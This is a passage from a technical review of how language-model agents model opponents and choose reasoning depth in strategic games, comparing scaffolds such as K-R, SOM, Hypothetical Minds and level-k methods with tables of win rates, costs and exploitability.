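*SOM* (Cao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) has the model describe how the opponent reaches a decision as a graph. At first, the graph links everything the agent can observe directly to the opponent's action. After each move, the model suggests what may have led from the observations to the action, and another call extracts the intermediate step and adds it to the graph. The program counts how often each step comes up and keeps the two most frequent.

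In the 0.8 guessing game, the graph for one opponent linked the last round's average to that player's estimate of the next average, and linked the player's past choices to an "adjustment strategy". The estimate and the strategy both led to the chosen number. In the auction, the graph linked low health to urgency, and urgency to a bid. To predict a move, the model works through the graph one node at a time, with examples of earlier reasoning about the same opponent. The program stores an example only if it led to a correct prediction.

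Frequency is a weaker test than prediction. An intermediate step stays in the graph because the model keeps proposing it, perhaps only because it sounds plausible. Cao and colleagues acknowledge that the links are dependencies inferred from observation and may not reflect how the opponent decides.

This is the only one of the five opponent-modelling papers here to report scores for K-R. All methods ran on GPT-4o and received the history of five practice games, during which SOM built its graph. The evaluation then covered ten games against each type of opponent, and each guessing game lasted five rounds.

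| Method of the four opponents | Guessing: chain of thought | Guessing: K-R | Guessing: SOM | Auction: K-R | Auction: SOM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct prompt | 0.68 | 0.84 | 0.80 | 8.1 | 9.1 |
| Chain of thought | 0.16 | 0.54 | 0.61 | 8.4 | 8.8 |
| Tree of Thoughts | 0.54 | 0.48 | 0.59 | 7.8 | 8.3 |
| Reflexion | 0.32 | 0.45 | 0.47 | 7.4 | 8.1 |
| K-R | 0.28 | 0.24 | 0.39 | 5.6 | 7.9 |
| SOM | 0.09 | 0.17 | 0.19 | 6.1 | 4.9 |
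| Mixed | 0.36 | 0.42 | 0.64 | 6.2 | 7.4 |
| Average | 0.35 | 0.45 | 0.53 | 7.1 | 7.8 |

The guessing columns show the share of rounds won, and the auction columns show days survived out of 10. SOM has a higher average than K-R in both games, but the paired test that Zhang and colleagues used gives p-values of about 0.06 for the guessing game and 0.13 for the auction. K-R outlasted SOM in an auction against four SOM players.

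The results also provide an independent check on K-R, which again beat chain of thought, this time with a newer model and another team's code. Its margin in the guessing game was 0.10, compared with 0.22 in the original experiments. K-R did slightly worse than chain of thought against opponents using Tree of Thoughts or K-R itself.

Cao and colleagues then added SOM's components one at a time in guessing games against chain-of-thought opponents. "Error" is the average gap between predicted and actual choices, as a percentage of the actual choice.

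| Version | Error | Share of rounds won |
|---|---|---|
| Direct prompt | 43.0% | 0.04 |
| Observations linked straight to the action | 30.4% | 0.19 |
| With intermediate steps | 27.1% | 0.51 |
| With pruning | 26.9% | 0.54 |
| With stored examples (full SOM) | 25.3% | 0.61 |

The win rate did not rise in proportion to prediction accuracy. The first addition cut the error by 12.6 points and raised the win rate by 0.15, while the intermediate steps cut the error by only 3.3 points but raised the win rate by 0.32. Small improvements may matter more once predictions are close enough to decide a round. Alternatively, the intermediate steps may help the model choose its own number, since little reasoning remains once it has written out an estimate of the next average.

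### Acting on a correct prediction

An agent can predict its opponent correctly and still play badly. Liu, Zhang and Wen (2026), in *Solving Repeated Games with Large Language Model*, argue that this happens to Hypothetical Minds, using the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma as an example. In each round, two cooperators get 6 each, two defectors get 2 each, and a lone defector gets 10 while the other player gets 0. A tit-for-tat opponent cooperates first and then copies the agent's previous move. Against this opponent, an agent that always defects gets 10 in the first round and 2 in each later round, or 28 over ten rounds. In their version of the game, where tit-for-tat always defects in round 10, an agent that cooperates for the first nine rounds and then defects gets 56.

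Their agent, the Reflective Hypothetical Mind (RHM), keeps the scoring rule and the 0.7 threshold and tracks three hypotheses, which vote on the opponent's next move. After each round, it also computes its regret, the difference between what it earned and the most it could have earned given the opponent's actual move. An adaptation module then rates each candidate strategy by

(1 − λ) × expected payoff − λ × regret,

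where λ is a weight between 0 and 1. The agent keeps a strategy that is working and otherwise switches or asks the model for a new one.

This regret term doesn't seem able to produce the cooperation that RHM achieves. Cooperating has a regret of 10 − 6 = 4 if the opponent cooperated and 2 − 0 = 2 if the opponent defected. Defecting never has any regret, so the term always favours the move that starts the cycle of defection. Something else must bring RHM back to cooperation, perhaps the model's judgement of how a strategy will play out over many rounds. The paper's convergence theorem doesn't resolve this, because it assumes an opponent whose mix of moves never changes, and tit-for-tat reacts to every move.

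Liu, Zhang and Wen's criticism of Hypothetical Minds also conflicts with the agent's original results. In the grid-world Prisoner's Dilemma, it earned 52.5 against tit-for-tat, more than any other agent, and its developers observed it cooperating consistently and forgiving occasional defections. Liu, Zhang and Wen ran their own version on GPT-4o with a plain payoff table, so the failure they report may come from the new prompts or the shorter game.

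They tested RHM on four games, with five runs per opponent, and report the rewards in charts:

- In the Prisoner's Dilemma, RHM did best against three of six opponents. The plain model with no scaffold did best against the other three.
- In a coordination game where the players prefer different meeting points, RHM earned the most against most opponents.
- In rock-paper-scissors, it did best overall, but about as well as Hypothetical Minds against opponents that never changed their move.
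- In Colonel Blotto, where players divide troops among three battlefields, its lead grew with the number of troops.

The last result is meant to show that RHM can handle very large sets of strategies. The paper counts 784 allocations for six troops, but that is the number of pairs of allocations. Each player has only 28 to choose from, so a program could check each one against the predicted move. This check would be a good baseline for the adaptation module because it would choose a response to the predicted move without further reasoning by the model.

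The Prisoner's Dilemma poses another problem for any scaffold that scores hypotheses. As long as the agent cooperates, "always cooperates", "tit-for-tat" and "cooperates until the first defection" make the same predictions, so all three pass the threshold together. Only a defection by the agent can begin to separate them, and against the third type it ends cooperation for the rest of the game. A hypothesis that scores highly because it fits the situations so far can therefore still be wrong about how the opponent would respond to something new, which is what the agent needs to know when it considers changing its strategy.

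### Choosing between simulation and a written theory

The choice of method depends first on how much history with the opponent is available. A K-R simulation can predict an opponent's move in the first round. Hypothetical Minds needs at least four correct predictions before it accepts a theory, which takes up much of a ten-round game, and SOM had 25 rounds of practice in the guessing game. In a single negotiation with a stranger, a developer has little choice but to simulate, unless the agent has a stored theory from earlier encounters with similar opponents.

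With enough history, the choice depends on how closely the opponent resembles the model. In the guessing game, K-R beat SOM only against opponents that answered a direct prompt, and at K=2 K-R's simulator is nearly a copy of those opponents. K-R fell furthest behind against the mixed group of four opponents, which reasoned in different ways. The opponents in the poker and grid-world experiments were trained programs or fixed rules, and there is no evidence that GPT-4 in their place would never fold or would always play rock.

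A written theory can also make up for a weak model. Cao and colleagues had Llama 3 8B play guessing games against GPT-4o, a much larger model, which used chain of thought. When Llama also used chain of thought, its win rate was 0.07 and its prediction error was 76%. With a graph and examples that GPT-4o had built, its win rate rose to 0.31 and its error fell to 46%. If Llama had simulated its opponent, it would have used a weaker player's choices to predict a stronger player's. The experiment doesn't show that the theory has to be about the right opponent, because a graph built from a different opponent might also have helped by giving Llama a sensible order of steps.

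A written theory about an opponent is especially useful when a game hides information and later reveals it. In Leduc Hold'em, Suspicion-Agent uses the revealed cards to work out what the opponent's earlier bets meant. Without those cards, it lost 45 chips to CFR+ over 50 hands instead of 16, and won 18 from DMC instead of 36, although the paper's discussion describes the DMC result the other way round. If the information stays hidden, as a negotiator's private values often do, the agent can test a theory only against the opponent's visible moves. Different private values may explain those moves equally well, whether the agent writes a theory or simulates the opponent.

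In a two-player game, K-R at K=2 makes two model calls per round throughout, while the hypothesis module of Hypothetical Minds makes eight at a time until it accepts a theory and two after that. The most expensive episodes for Hypothetical Minds tended to be its worst, because the module keeps searching if it fails to find a good theory. Its average episode of 1,000 steps cost about $10 with GPT-4, compared with $4 for PlanReAct. Suspicion-Agent cost nearly $1 per hand, which explains the small samples.

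SOM uses more tokens per game than K-R, even after it has built its graph. In the guessing game, SOM used about 97,000 tokens per game while building the graph and 36,000 afterwards, compared with 25,000 for K-R. In the auction, it used 265,000 while building and 61,000 afterwards, compared with 49,000 for K-R. A longer series of games lowers SOM's average by spreading the tokens used for building over more games, but SOM still has to play better to justify the extra tokens.

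A developer can also combine the two approaches. A K-R simulation predicts a move, so a program can score it by the same rule as the written hypotheses. The program would use the simulation's predictions in the first rounds, when no hypothesis has a record, and switch to a hypothesis once that hypothesis scored higher than the simulation. Cao and colleagues only compared simulation against written hypotheses, so their results don't show whether a combination would beat either one alone.

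## Choosing how many levels to impose

Any scaffold that simulates opponents recursively needs a setting for how deep the recursion goes. In level-k theory, the right depth is one level above the opponent's, because a player who overestimates how deeply the others reason prepares for moves they won't make.

### Overshooting in the guessing game

Suppose four opponents all choose 40, the level-1 number in the 0.8 game. If the fifth player chooses x, the target is 0.8 × (160 + x)/5, or 25.6 + 0.16x, so the fifth player hits the target by choosing about 30.5. The table shows how the fifth player does with different expectations about the others.

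| Expects the others at | Chooses | Target | Player's distance | Opponents' distance | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 40 | 32.0 | 8.0 | 8.0 | all five tie, nobody scores |
| 40 | 32 | 30.7 | 1.3 | 9.3 | wins |
| 32 | 26 | 29.8 | 3.8 | 10.2 | wins |
| 25.6 | 20 | 28.8 | 8.8 | 11.2 | wins |
| 20.5 | 16 | 28.2 | 12.2 | 11.8 | loses |

The level-2 choice of 32 is closest to the target. Going one or two levels further still wins, because any whole number from 17 to 39 beats four opponents who choose 40. The winning range is this wide only because the opponents all choose the same number. If they choose 33, 41, 42 and 44, their average is still 40 and a choice of 32 still wins, but 26 loses to the opponent who chose 33.

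Zhang and colleagues tested K-R against scripted opponents that always chose 40. At K=2, it won 97% of rounds, while a direct prompt won 65%. Other scripted opponents repeated the previous round's target, so the best reply was one step below that target. K-R won 75% of those rounds, and no other method won more than 27%.

When the researchers scattered the script's choices around the previous target, with a variance of 5, K-R won only 18%, about what chance would give. This may be partly because an extra level changes the choice less as the numbers fall. It lowers the choice by 8 at 40 but by only 2 at 10, which is about the size of the scatter.

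### K=2 against K=3

Zhang and colleagues also compared two depths of K-R directly, using GPT-4 for all the players.

| Four opponents | Player | Guessing game, share of rounds won | Auction, days survived |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct prompt | Direct prompt | 0.43 | 5.9 |
| Direct prompt | K=2 | 0.82 | 9.4 |
| Direct prompt | K=3 | 0.77 | 9.4 |
| K=2 | Direct prompt | 0.04 | 4.1 |
| K=2 | K=2 | 0.52 | 6.8 |
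| K=2 | K=3 | 0.60 | 8.3 |

The guessing-game results match the theory. K=3 did slightly worse than K=2 against direct prompts, where it was two steps ahead, but better against K=2 opponents, where it was one step ahead. Zhang and colleagues conclude that reasoning one level above the opponent gives an advantage and that a second level may bring diminishing returns through "over-anticipation".

The differences are too small to establish this. Even if all 100 rounds per cell were independent, the drop of 0.05 would be less than one standard error, and the gain of 0.08 would be just over one. In the auction, if survival typically varied by two days from game to game, the gain of 1.5 days would be about 1.7 standard errors.

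The guessing-game gain against K=2 opponents may be larger than it looks, because ties count as wins and K=2 players often tie with one another. A K=3 player tends to choose a lower number than its four opponents, so it probably shared fewer of its wins.

Overshooting also does less harm in the auction. A player who overestimates the other bids still gets the water and loses only some money, whereas in the guessing game an overshoot moves the player away from the target. The K=2 player already survived 9.4 days out of 10, so K=3 had little room to improve.

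Too little depth hurt performance far more than too much. Against K=2 opponents, the direct-prompt player won 4% of rounds in the guessing game and survived barely longer than the minimum of four days in the auction. Chain of thought, a fairer comparison, still won only 15% of rounds and survived 5.5 days. In these two games, a developer who doesn't know the opponents' depth should therefore prefer one level too many to one too few.

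### Measured depth and higher-order beliefs

Zhang and colleagues claim that K-R gives the model higher-order beliefs, meaning beliefs about what others believe. They cite the guessing game, where the depth of GPT-4's first-round choices rose with K and at K=3 nearly matched the newspaper readers' 1.91. But multiplying the direct answer by 0.8 for each added level produces a similar rise.

| Setting | Average choice | Depth | Direct answer times 0.8 per added level | Depth by arithmetic |
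|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct prompt | 47.3 | 0.25 | 47.3 | 0.25 |
| K=2 | 38.4 | 1.18 | 37.8 | 1.25 |
| K=3 | 32.8 | 1.89 | 30.3 | 2.25 |

Each level of the scaffold passes a set of predictions to a call that averages them and multiplies the average by about 0.8, so by construction each level adds roughly one step. If K=4 added as much as K=3 did, the depth would reach about 2.6, close to the 2.63 that Zhang and colleagues list for game theorists, but the model would understand the game no better than before.

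The final call at K=3 differs from the one at K=2 only in having lower predicted numbers. No single call has to represent what one player believes about another's beliefs, because the program does the nesting. The scaffold as a whole computes a nested prediction, which may be all a developer needs, but the measured depth isn't evidence that the model has acquired higher-order beliefs. Chain of thought also went slightly deeper than K=2 without any simulated opponents.

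Tests of theory of mind, the ability to reason about other people's mental states, have a related problem. In *Beyond Belief Nesting*, You, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue that a question can contain several nested beliefs but be answerable by a shortcut that requires fewer. They define a question's effective order by whether a distinct event supports each added layer of belief. On questions that meet this standard, four frontier models prompted directly answered 73.5% correctly at first order and 20.0% at fourth order, and people also struggled. In the 0.8 game, a deeper level adds another multiplication but no new event.

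A game measures depth better when the next level's move doesn't continue a simple pattern. Zhang and Sarkar built such a game with five players in a ring, each of whom requests between 1 and 20 points and receives that amount. A player earns a bonus of 10 for requesting exactly 3 less than the left neighbour, and a bonus of 3 for requesting exactly 7 more than the right neighbour. With an anchor of 20, the requests at levels 0 to 5 are 20, 17, 14, 11, 18 and 15. A model that just subtracts 3 each time plays 8 at level 4, where the best response is 18.

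### When the other player is a partner

Deeper reasoning can leave both sides worse off. Zhang and colleagues had models at K=1 to K=4 play the Prisoner's Dilemma ten times per pairing. Two K=1 players cooperated every time, and two K=3 players defected every time. Against a K=1 player, which always cooperated, a K=2 player defected 3 times, a K=3 player 9 times and a K=4 player all 10 times.

Level-k theory doesn't explain this gradual change. In a single round, defecting gives a higher payoff whatever the other player does, so a single best-response step should be enough to produce defection. The extra levels evidently changed the model's play by some means other than correcting its prediction of the opponent.

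When both players want the same outcome, success depends on the difference between their reasoning depths. Mu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Theory of Mind for LLM-based Multi-Agent Coordination*, found that pairs of agents coordinated well when their depths were one apart and badly when they were equal or two apart. They call depths one apart "aligned", so an agent aligned with its partner reasons one level above or below it. Their orders of theory of mind start from 0, as the classic levels do.

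Their simplest task shows why. Two agents repeatedly choose A or B without communicating, and each gets 5 points if their choices differ and nothing if they are the same. Each game starts after a failed round, say with both agents on A:

- An order-0 agent treats the partner's last choice as fixed, so it switches to B.
- An order-1 agent expects the partner to switch, so it stays on A.
- An order-2 agent expects the partner to stay, so it switches to B.

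Two agents of the same order fail again, because two order-0 agents both switch and two order-1 agents both stay. An order-0 agent and an order-1 agent succeed at once. It doesn't matter which of them reasons further, since one correct prediction is enough for both, whereas in a contest each player wants to be the one who does.

Order-0 and order-2 agents make the same move in this game, much as levels 0 and 2 do in the one-shot negotiation. They fail to coordinate because they have only two options to alternate between, so this failure doesn't show that a gap of two orders is harmful in general.

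Besides this matrix game, Mu and colleagues used two grid games, in which the agents have to reach their own targets without blocking each other, and a version of Overcooked, in which they cook and deliver onion soup in a shared kitchen. All the agents ran on Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, with 30 repetitions per pairing.

### Estimating the partner's depth

Mu and colleagues then built an agent that works out its partner's order during play. At each step:

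1. The agent simulates three versions of the partner, at orders 0, 1 and 2, and gets a predicted move from each.
2. It selects one of the three predictions, based on how accurate each version has been.
3. It chooses the move that fits best with the selected prediction.
4. It observes the partner's real move and records a mistake for every version that predicted something else.

The researchers tried two rules for choosing a version. Follow-the-Leader uses the version with the fewest mistakes. Hedge multiplies a version's weight by about 0.37 after each mistake, then picks a version at random in proportion to the weights. If the same version is right every round and the other two are wrong, Hedge has a 58% chance of picking the right one after one round and a 91% chance after three.

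The ranges below cover the averages for the different pairings. The matrix-game scores are for the setting where agents see only their partner's previous choice. In the other tasks, fewer steps are better, and an unfinished task counts as taking the maximum number of steps.

| Pairing | Matrix game, points out of 75 | Grid game 1, steps out of 30 | Grid game 2, steps out of 30 | Overcooked, steps out of 100 |
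|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed orders, one apart | 75 | 5.9–6.1 | 7.1–8.1 | 44–51 |
| Fixed orders, equal or two apart | 0 | 23.4–30 | 29.9–30 | 84–100 |
| Follow-the-Leader with a fixed partner | 70–75 | 5.9–7.8 | 7.0–10.5 | 44–52 |
| Follow-the-Leader with its own copy | 0 | 20.9 | 27.2 | 51 |
| Hedge with a fixed partner | 70–73 | 6.0–8.2 | 8.1–10.1 | 46–58 |
| Hedge with its own copy | 68 | 7.6 | 8.6 | 51 |

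With fixed partners, the adaptive agent did nearly as well as a correctly paired agent. Follow-the-Leader scored 70 with an order-1 partner, which is the score after one failed round. It had presumably started by assuming the partner was order 0.

Two copies of the Follow-the-Leader agent scored 0 in the matrix game because they started with the same guess, saw it fail and revised it in the same way. Hedge's random choices break this symmetry, so a scaffold that may meet another adaptive agent should include some randomness. Purely random choices would have averaged 37.5 points, far more than the mismatched pairs scored.

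The agent learns only in rounds where its simulated partners would act differently. In one Overcooked game, it learned nothing for four steps because the two players didn't get in each other's way. At step 5, both headed for the pot, and the order-0 partner ran into the agent. In another game, an order-1 partner waited instead, and one such event was enough to shift the weights.

These conditions make depth easier to estimate, since the partner ran on the same model and one of the three simulated versions was nearly a copy of it. Mu and colleagues also tested the agent in Overcooked with a planning program and an agent trained by reinforcement learning, and it classified both as order 0 most of the time. In games between agents of different types, the Follow-the-Leader version averaged 48.1 steps, compared with 49.1 for the trained agent and 56.0 for a fixed order-1 agent. It could therefore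 work with unfamiliar partners, but had no clear advantage over the trained agent.

Matching depths matters less when more combinations of moves succeed and when agents choose less predictably. Mu and colleagues added a third option to the matrix game and raised the model's temperature from 0.1 to 0.9. The average gap between aligned and misaligned pairs fell from 75 points to about 7. They changed both things at once, so it is unclear which mattered more. In this version, the aligned pair of orders 1 and 2 averaged only 46.5 points in one of its two seating arrangements, less than the 50 that random choices would earn.

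An estimate of the other player's depth is also useful only if that depth stays the same for a while. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* reports that Qwen 2.5 models of all sizes kept their contributions to a shared pot steady or raised them over ten rounds, whereas people's contributions fell. The paper interprets this as a fixed level of reasoning. But a player who cares only about money does best by contributing nothing, whatever the others do, so such a player would contribute nothing at every level above 0. The steady contributions suggest that the models didn't adapt during the game, which helps with estimation, but they don't show how deeply the models reason.

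### Opponents deeper than the simulation allows

An agent cannot correctly estimate its opponent's level if the opponent reasons more deeply than any version the agent considers. *ℵ-IPOMDP* (Alon, Barnby and colleagues, 2024) analyses this case with planning programs that update exact probabilities about their opponents. It does not test language models. It numbers depths from −1, so its depth 0 corresponds to classic level 1.

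The main example is a 12-round ultimatum game. Each round, a sender offers a receiver a share of one unit of money, and both get nothing if the receiver refuses. The level-1 receiver considers only level-0 senders, who either make random offers or start low and raise their offers after a refusal, up to a limit. Refusing is worthwhile only against the second type, so the receiver accepts every offer from a random sender.

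A level-2 sender can simulate this reasoning. It starts with a fairly high offer. A sender who starts low would almost never do this, so the receiver concludes that the offers are random. The sender then cuts its offers sharply, but the receiver doesn't change its mind, because a random sender is as likely to make a low offer as a high one. On average, the sender kept 40 to 70% more than the receiver expected, depending on the sender's type. Further rounds don't correct the mistake, because the true explanation isn't among the receiver's hypotheses. A receiver given another level is still vulnerable to a sender one level deeper.

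Alon and colleagues solve this by having the receiver detect when none of its hypotheses fits, even if it can't work out why. For each type of sender, the program simulates many games and compares them with the real one. It checks whether the pattern of offers is typical, for instance by testing whether a compression program shrinks the sequence unusually well, which would indicate too much repetition. It also checks whether the receiver's total earnings are within the expected range. If a type fails either check, the program rules it out for the rest of the game.

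Once every type has failed, the receiver stops relying on its predictions and refuses all further offers. Refusing hurts both players, but a deeper sender can foresee it and so has a reason to make better offers. In one setting, the sender's earnings relative to the receiver's fell by more than 40%. In zero-sum games, the player falls back on the move that limits the worst possible outcome.

Strict checks can also flag a sender who really is random, and the receiver then refuses money for no benefit. Some settings cut the receiver's earnings against a deceptive sender by more than half compared with having no protection. The best settings differed between types of sender, and a sender that knows the checks can stay just within them. The threat also doesn't deter an opponent that reasons too shallowly to foresee it.

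### Setting the depth in practice

A developer can combine these methods by starting with few levels and adding more only when the evidence supports it. The program should control the depth, because models that choose their own may reason through too many levels. Zhang and Sarkar found that models often correctly identified a non-strategic opponent from its past moves but still reasoned several steps beyond the single best response they needed.

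1. **Start one step above direct play.** In K-R this means K=2. The developer should first ask the model for several direct answers, to see which level it already plays at.
2. **Estimate depth from failed predictions.** The program records a prediction at each level and compares their errors in rounds where they differ. It then plays one level above the most accurate one. The simulations used for this should leave out the opponent's history, which would blur the levels. If the other side may also be adapting, the program should choose between levels at random, weighted by their accuracy.
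3. **Watch for an opponent that no level fits.** Repeated samples at each level show how much error to expect from randomness alone. If every level keeps missing by more than that, the agent should fall back on a rule that doesn't depend on predictions, such as a minimum acceptable price in a negotiation.
4. **Stop when another level no longer changes the move.** In the guessing game, one more level turns a choice of 40 into 32, but a choice of 2 becomes 1.6 and rounds back to 2. In a game where the levels cycle, such as the choice between A and B, the move keeps changing however many levels the program adds, so the estimate from step 2 has to set the limit.

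## What the scaffolds add to newer models and to models trained for games

The best-known gains from K-R and ReCon come from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which reason very little before answering unless prompted to. Many later models write out a long chain of reasoning first, and may consider the other players without being asked. For these models, an imposed procedure could be redundant or could disrupt reasoning that was already going well. Running the same model with and without the procedure would show whether it helps, but few researchers have done this.

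### Adding a prediction step to recent models

Xie and colleagues made this comparison in their hide-and-seek game. In each round, both players choose one of two actions. The seeker gains a point if the choices match and loses one if they differ, and the hider scores the opposite. In one condition, the model gave only its choice. In the other, it first had to state the opponent's strategy, the opponent's next action and its own best reply.

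The added steps raised the score of OpenAI's GPT-5.4 by 9.0 points per 50-round match (95% confidence interval 3.9 to 14.1) when it played as hider against an opponent that models how other players learn. That is four or five more rounds won per match. As seeker, it gained only 1.7 points, which could be due to chance.

The researchers turned off GPT-5.4's reasoning for this test, so the baseline was as weak as the direct prompt in the K-R experiments. A free-form chain of thought would have been a fairer baseline.

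In a separate test, with reasoning left on at a medium setting, GPT-5.4 read records of 24 matches and forecast the opponent's next action, either directly or after estimating what the opponent expected it to do. The estimation step is close to ReCon's second-order step. It made the forecasts slightly more accurate, but the difference was well within chance, and the estimates themselves were less accurate than a constant guess of 50%. Because the matches were recordings, the test doesn't show how the step would have affected play.

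The prediction steps had no clear effect on Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 35B. The older Qwen 2.5 32B played much worse with them against an opponent that repeats a winning move and switches after a loss. Its score fell by 27 points as seeker and 32 as hider. The prompts in those runs also differed in other ways, and one hider instruction was ambiguous, so the steps may not explain the whole drop.

In *Beyond Sally-Anne*, Rocca, Boukortt and colleagues (2026) tested a prompt about the other player's knowledge in a cooperative word game. Two copies of a model, each with an assigned profession, must pick the same word from a list of four without communicating. The list has one word for each profession, one loosely linked to both, and one common word linked to neither. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, a reasoning model, picked the expected word in nearly every game when at least one player knew the other's profession,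 whatever the prompt.

When neither player knew, the sensible choice was the unrelated word. Gemini struggled to find it unless the prompt told it to reflect on its partner's identity and knowledge, so a frontier model that reasons at length can still overlook what its partner doesn't know. But the prompt also hints at the answer by pointing to the fact that decides it. Each model also played only ten games for each combination of prompt and condition.

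A scaffold can also have opposite effects on different models. *Scaffolding the Strategist* (Singh, 2026) tested four scaffolds, none of which simulates an opponent, on GPT-4.1-mini and on GPT-5-mini, which reasons before answering. The models answered eight questions about firms competing on location and price. The table shows how each scaffold changed the average score on a 10-point scale.

| Scaffold | GPT-4.1-mini | GPT-5-mini |
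|---|---|---|
| Commit to a framework before solving | +0.21 | −0.63 |
| Look for contradictions and resolve them | −0.27 | −0.76 |
| State principles, then predict, then decide | −0.40 | +0.31 |
| Argue against the conclusion, then defend or revise it | −0.57 | −1.47 |

Three of the four scaffolds made the reasoning model worse. The one that helped is the most similar to opponent simulation, because it also separates predicting from deciding. However, a paired test on the eight question averages gives a p-value of about 0.11 for that gain. The experiment also used only one model of each kind, so it can't show that built-in reasoning caused the reversal.

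No one has yet run a controlled test of K-R, ReCon or a similar multi-call scaffold on a 2026 frontier model. The experiments with GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro changed a single prompt, and every condition in Zhang and Sarkar's depth tests included a description or record of the opponent. It is therefore unknown whether separate simulation calls would improve a model that already reasons at length.

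### Does more structure make play more human?

Some researchers build scaffolds to imitate people rather than to win, for instance for social simulations. Trencsenyi, Mensfelt and Stathis (2025), in *Approximating Human Strategic Reasoning with LLM-Enhanced Recursive Reasoners Leveraging Multi-agent Hypergames*, based their scaffold on hypergames, in which players may hold different views of the game. A hypergame contains one game for each view, and the views can be nested: the game as I see it, as I think you see it, and as I think you think I see it.

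They used a guessing game with two players and a multiplier of 2/3. A program acts as umpire, pairing the players and checking their moves. Each player then goes through three steps:

1. The model reasons about the opponent and predicts a number.
2. It counts the nested beliefs in that reasoning. This count, κ (kappa), determines which nested view of the game the program records.
3. It chooses its own number in response to the prediction.

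Unlike K-R, which sets the depth of reasoning in advance, this scaffold lets the model reason to any depth and measures that depth afterwards. The researchers offer κ as a complement to the level calculated from the chosen number, since κ reflects the reasoning a player puts into words.

| Player | Average guess | Level from the guess | Average κ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students | 35.6 | 0.84 | – |
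| Professionals | 27.7 | 1.45 | – |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 29.7 | 1.28 | 2.17 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 22.9 | 1.92 | 2.17 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 15.3 | 2.92 | 2.57 |
| GPT-4o | 11.2 | 3.69 | 2.27 |

The two measures barely agree. GPT-4o's guesses were more than two levels deeper than Haiku's, but their κ values were almost the same. κ depends on how a model describes its reasoning and counts the layers, and there is no human κ to compare it with.

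The level inferred from a guess is also hard to interpret in this game. With two players, the target is a third of the sum of their numbers, so the lower number always wins. Any number below the opponent's is a best response, and 0 can never lose. About 10% of the students and 36% of the professionals chose 0, but none of the model agents did. A model can therefore match people's average guess and still miss what many of them recognized, that 0 can't lose.

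The study did not run the same models without the scaffold, so the hypergame may have contributed nothing to Haiku's closeness to human play. The human benchmark is also uncertain. A companion paper gives an average of 21.7 for the same number of professionals, so the 27.7 may be a misprint. An average of 21.7 would put the professionals at level 2.

The companion paper, *The Influence of Human-inspired Agentic Sophistication in LLM-driven Strategic Reasoners* (Trencsenyi, Mensfelt and Stathis, 2025), makes the missing comparison. Its Simple agent chooses a number in one call. Its Reasoner predicts the opponent's number in one call and chooses its own in a second. The researchers ran both designs on Claude 3.5 Haiku and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, using six prompts with different amounts of role description and guidance. They expected more sophisticated designs to play more like humans.

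The table shows their results averaged over the six prompts. The distribution gap is the Wasserstein distance, the average distance the guesses would have to move to match the distribution of people's guesses.

| Model and agent | Gap from people's average level | Distribution gap |
|---|---|---|
| Haiku, Simple | 0.54 | 19.3 |
| Haiku, Reasoner | 0.28 | 16.9 |
| Sonnet, Simple | 1.47 | 16.8 |
| Sonnet, Reasoner | 1.95 | 20.1 |

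The second call made Haiku behave more like people and Sonnet less like them. Agent type has no significant effect in the paper's regression, probably because the regression pools the two models and their opposite effects cancel out.

Sonnet already guessed lower than people did, and the prediction step usually lowered its guesses further. With the plainest prompt, its average guess fell from about 18 to about 13, going by the reported gaps, while people averaged 29. A stronger model may predict a more strategic opponent and guess even lower in response.

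The extra call also made Sonnet less likely to choose 0, which is the best answer in this game whatever the opponent does. The Simple agent chose 0 in 15% of games on average, and the Reasoner in 2%. Most of the Simple agent's zeros came from one prompt, which asked what kind of situation this was, what kind of person the agent was, and what such a person should do. With that prompt and no role description, the Simple agent chose 0 in 52% of games, compared with 8% for the Reasoner. Making the model predict a number and respond to it may have distracted it from noticing that it didn't need to predict the opponent at all.

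The Reasoner also had more trouble with unfamiliar rules. When the researchers changed the range to 100–200, it gave fewer valid guesses than the Simple agent on both models, possibly because it kept multiplying by 2/3, which soon leads to numbers below 100. With the plainest prompt, it also used 2.7 times as many tokens.

Neither study tests a model that reasons at length. Responses in the companion paper averaged a few hundred tokens, which suggests that Sonnet's extended thinking was off.

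### Exploitability

Win rates and closeness to human play both depend on who the opponents are. Exploitability, a stricter measure, is the most an opponent could gain, on average, by best-responding to a player's strategy. In rock-paper-scissors, with 1 point for a win and −1 for a loss, a player who always plays rock has an exploitability of 1. A player who chooses rock half the time and the other two a quarter each has an exploitability of 0.25, because an opponent who always plays paper wins half the rounds and loses a quarter. A player who chooses all three with equal probability has an exploitability of 0.

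Kempinski, Gemp and colleagues (2025), in *Game of Thoughts*, used this measure to test three algorithms based on level-k reasoning and related models. All three ran on Meta's Llama 2 70B, a model from 2023. The simplest, BRIRLM, works as follows:

1. The program asks the model for a move many times. The frequencies of the answers form the level-0 strategy.
2. It draws moves from the previous level's strategy, tells the model that the opponent will probably play each one, and collects the replies as candidates.
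3. It calculates each candidate's average payoff against a fresh sample of the previous level's moves, records the winner, and repeats this many times.
4. The share of these contests that each candidate wins becomes its probability in the next level's strategy.

K-R has no equivalent of step 3. The second algorithm, FPIRLM, draws the opponent's moves from all earlier levels with equal weight. The third, PSROLM, keeps a growing list of moves, calculates the Nash equilibrium of the game restricted to that list, and prompts the model for replies to that equilibrium.

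| Game | BRIRLM: previous level | FPIRLM: all earlier levels | PSROLM: equilibrium so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colonel Blotto | 1 | 0.22 | 0.27 |
| Tennis coach | 1 | 0.09 | 0.60 |
| All-pay auction | 0.64 | 0.63 | 0.059 |

BRIRLM was the most exploitable in all three games because its strategies repeated in a cycle. Each level beat the one just before it but could lose to still earlier ones. The cycle was three levels long in Blotto and four in the tennis game, in which two coaches each choose the order in which their four players compete. BRIRLM's payoff against the baselines therefore depended heavily on the level at which it stopped.

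K-R also responds to a single predicted level, so its moves would probably be highly exploitable in games like these. This matters less if the prediction is right, because the best response to a particular opponent is usually a single move, even though a different opponent could punish it. A developer who expects the same opponent every time can accept that risk, but an agent that faces strangers, or opponents who study it, needs a more mixed strategy.

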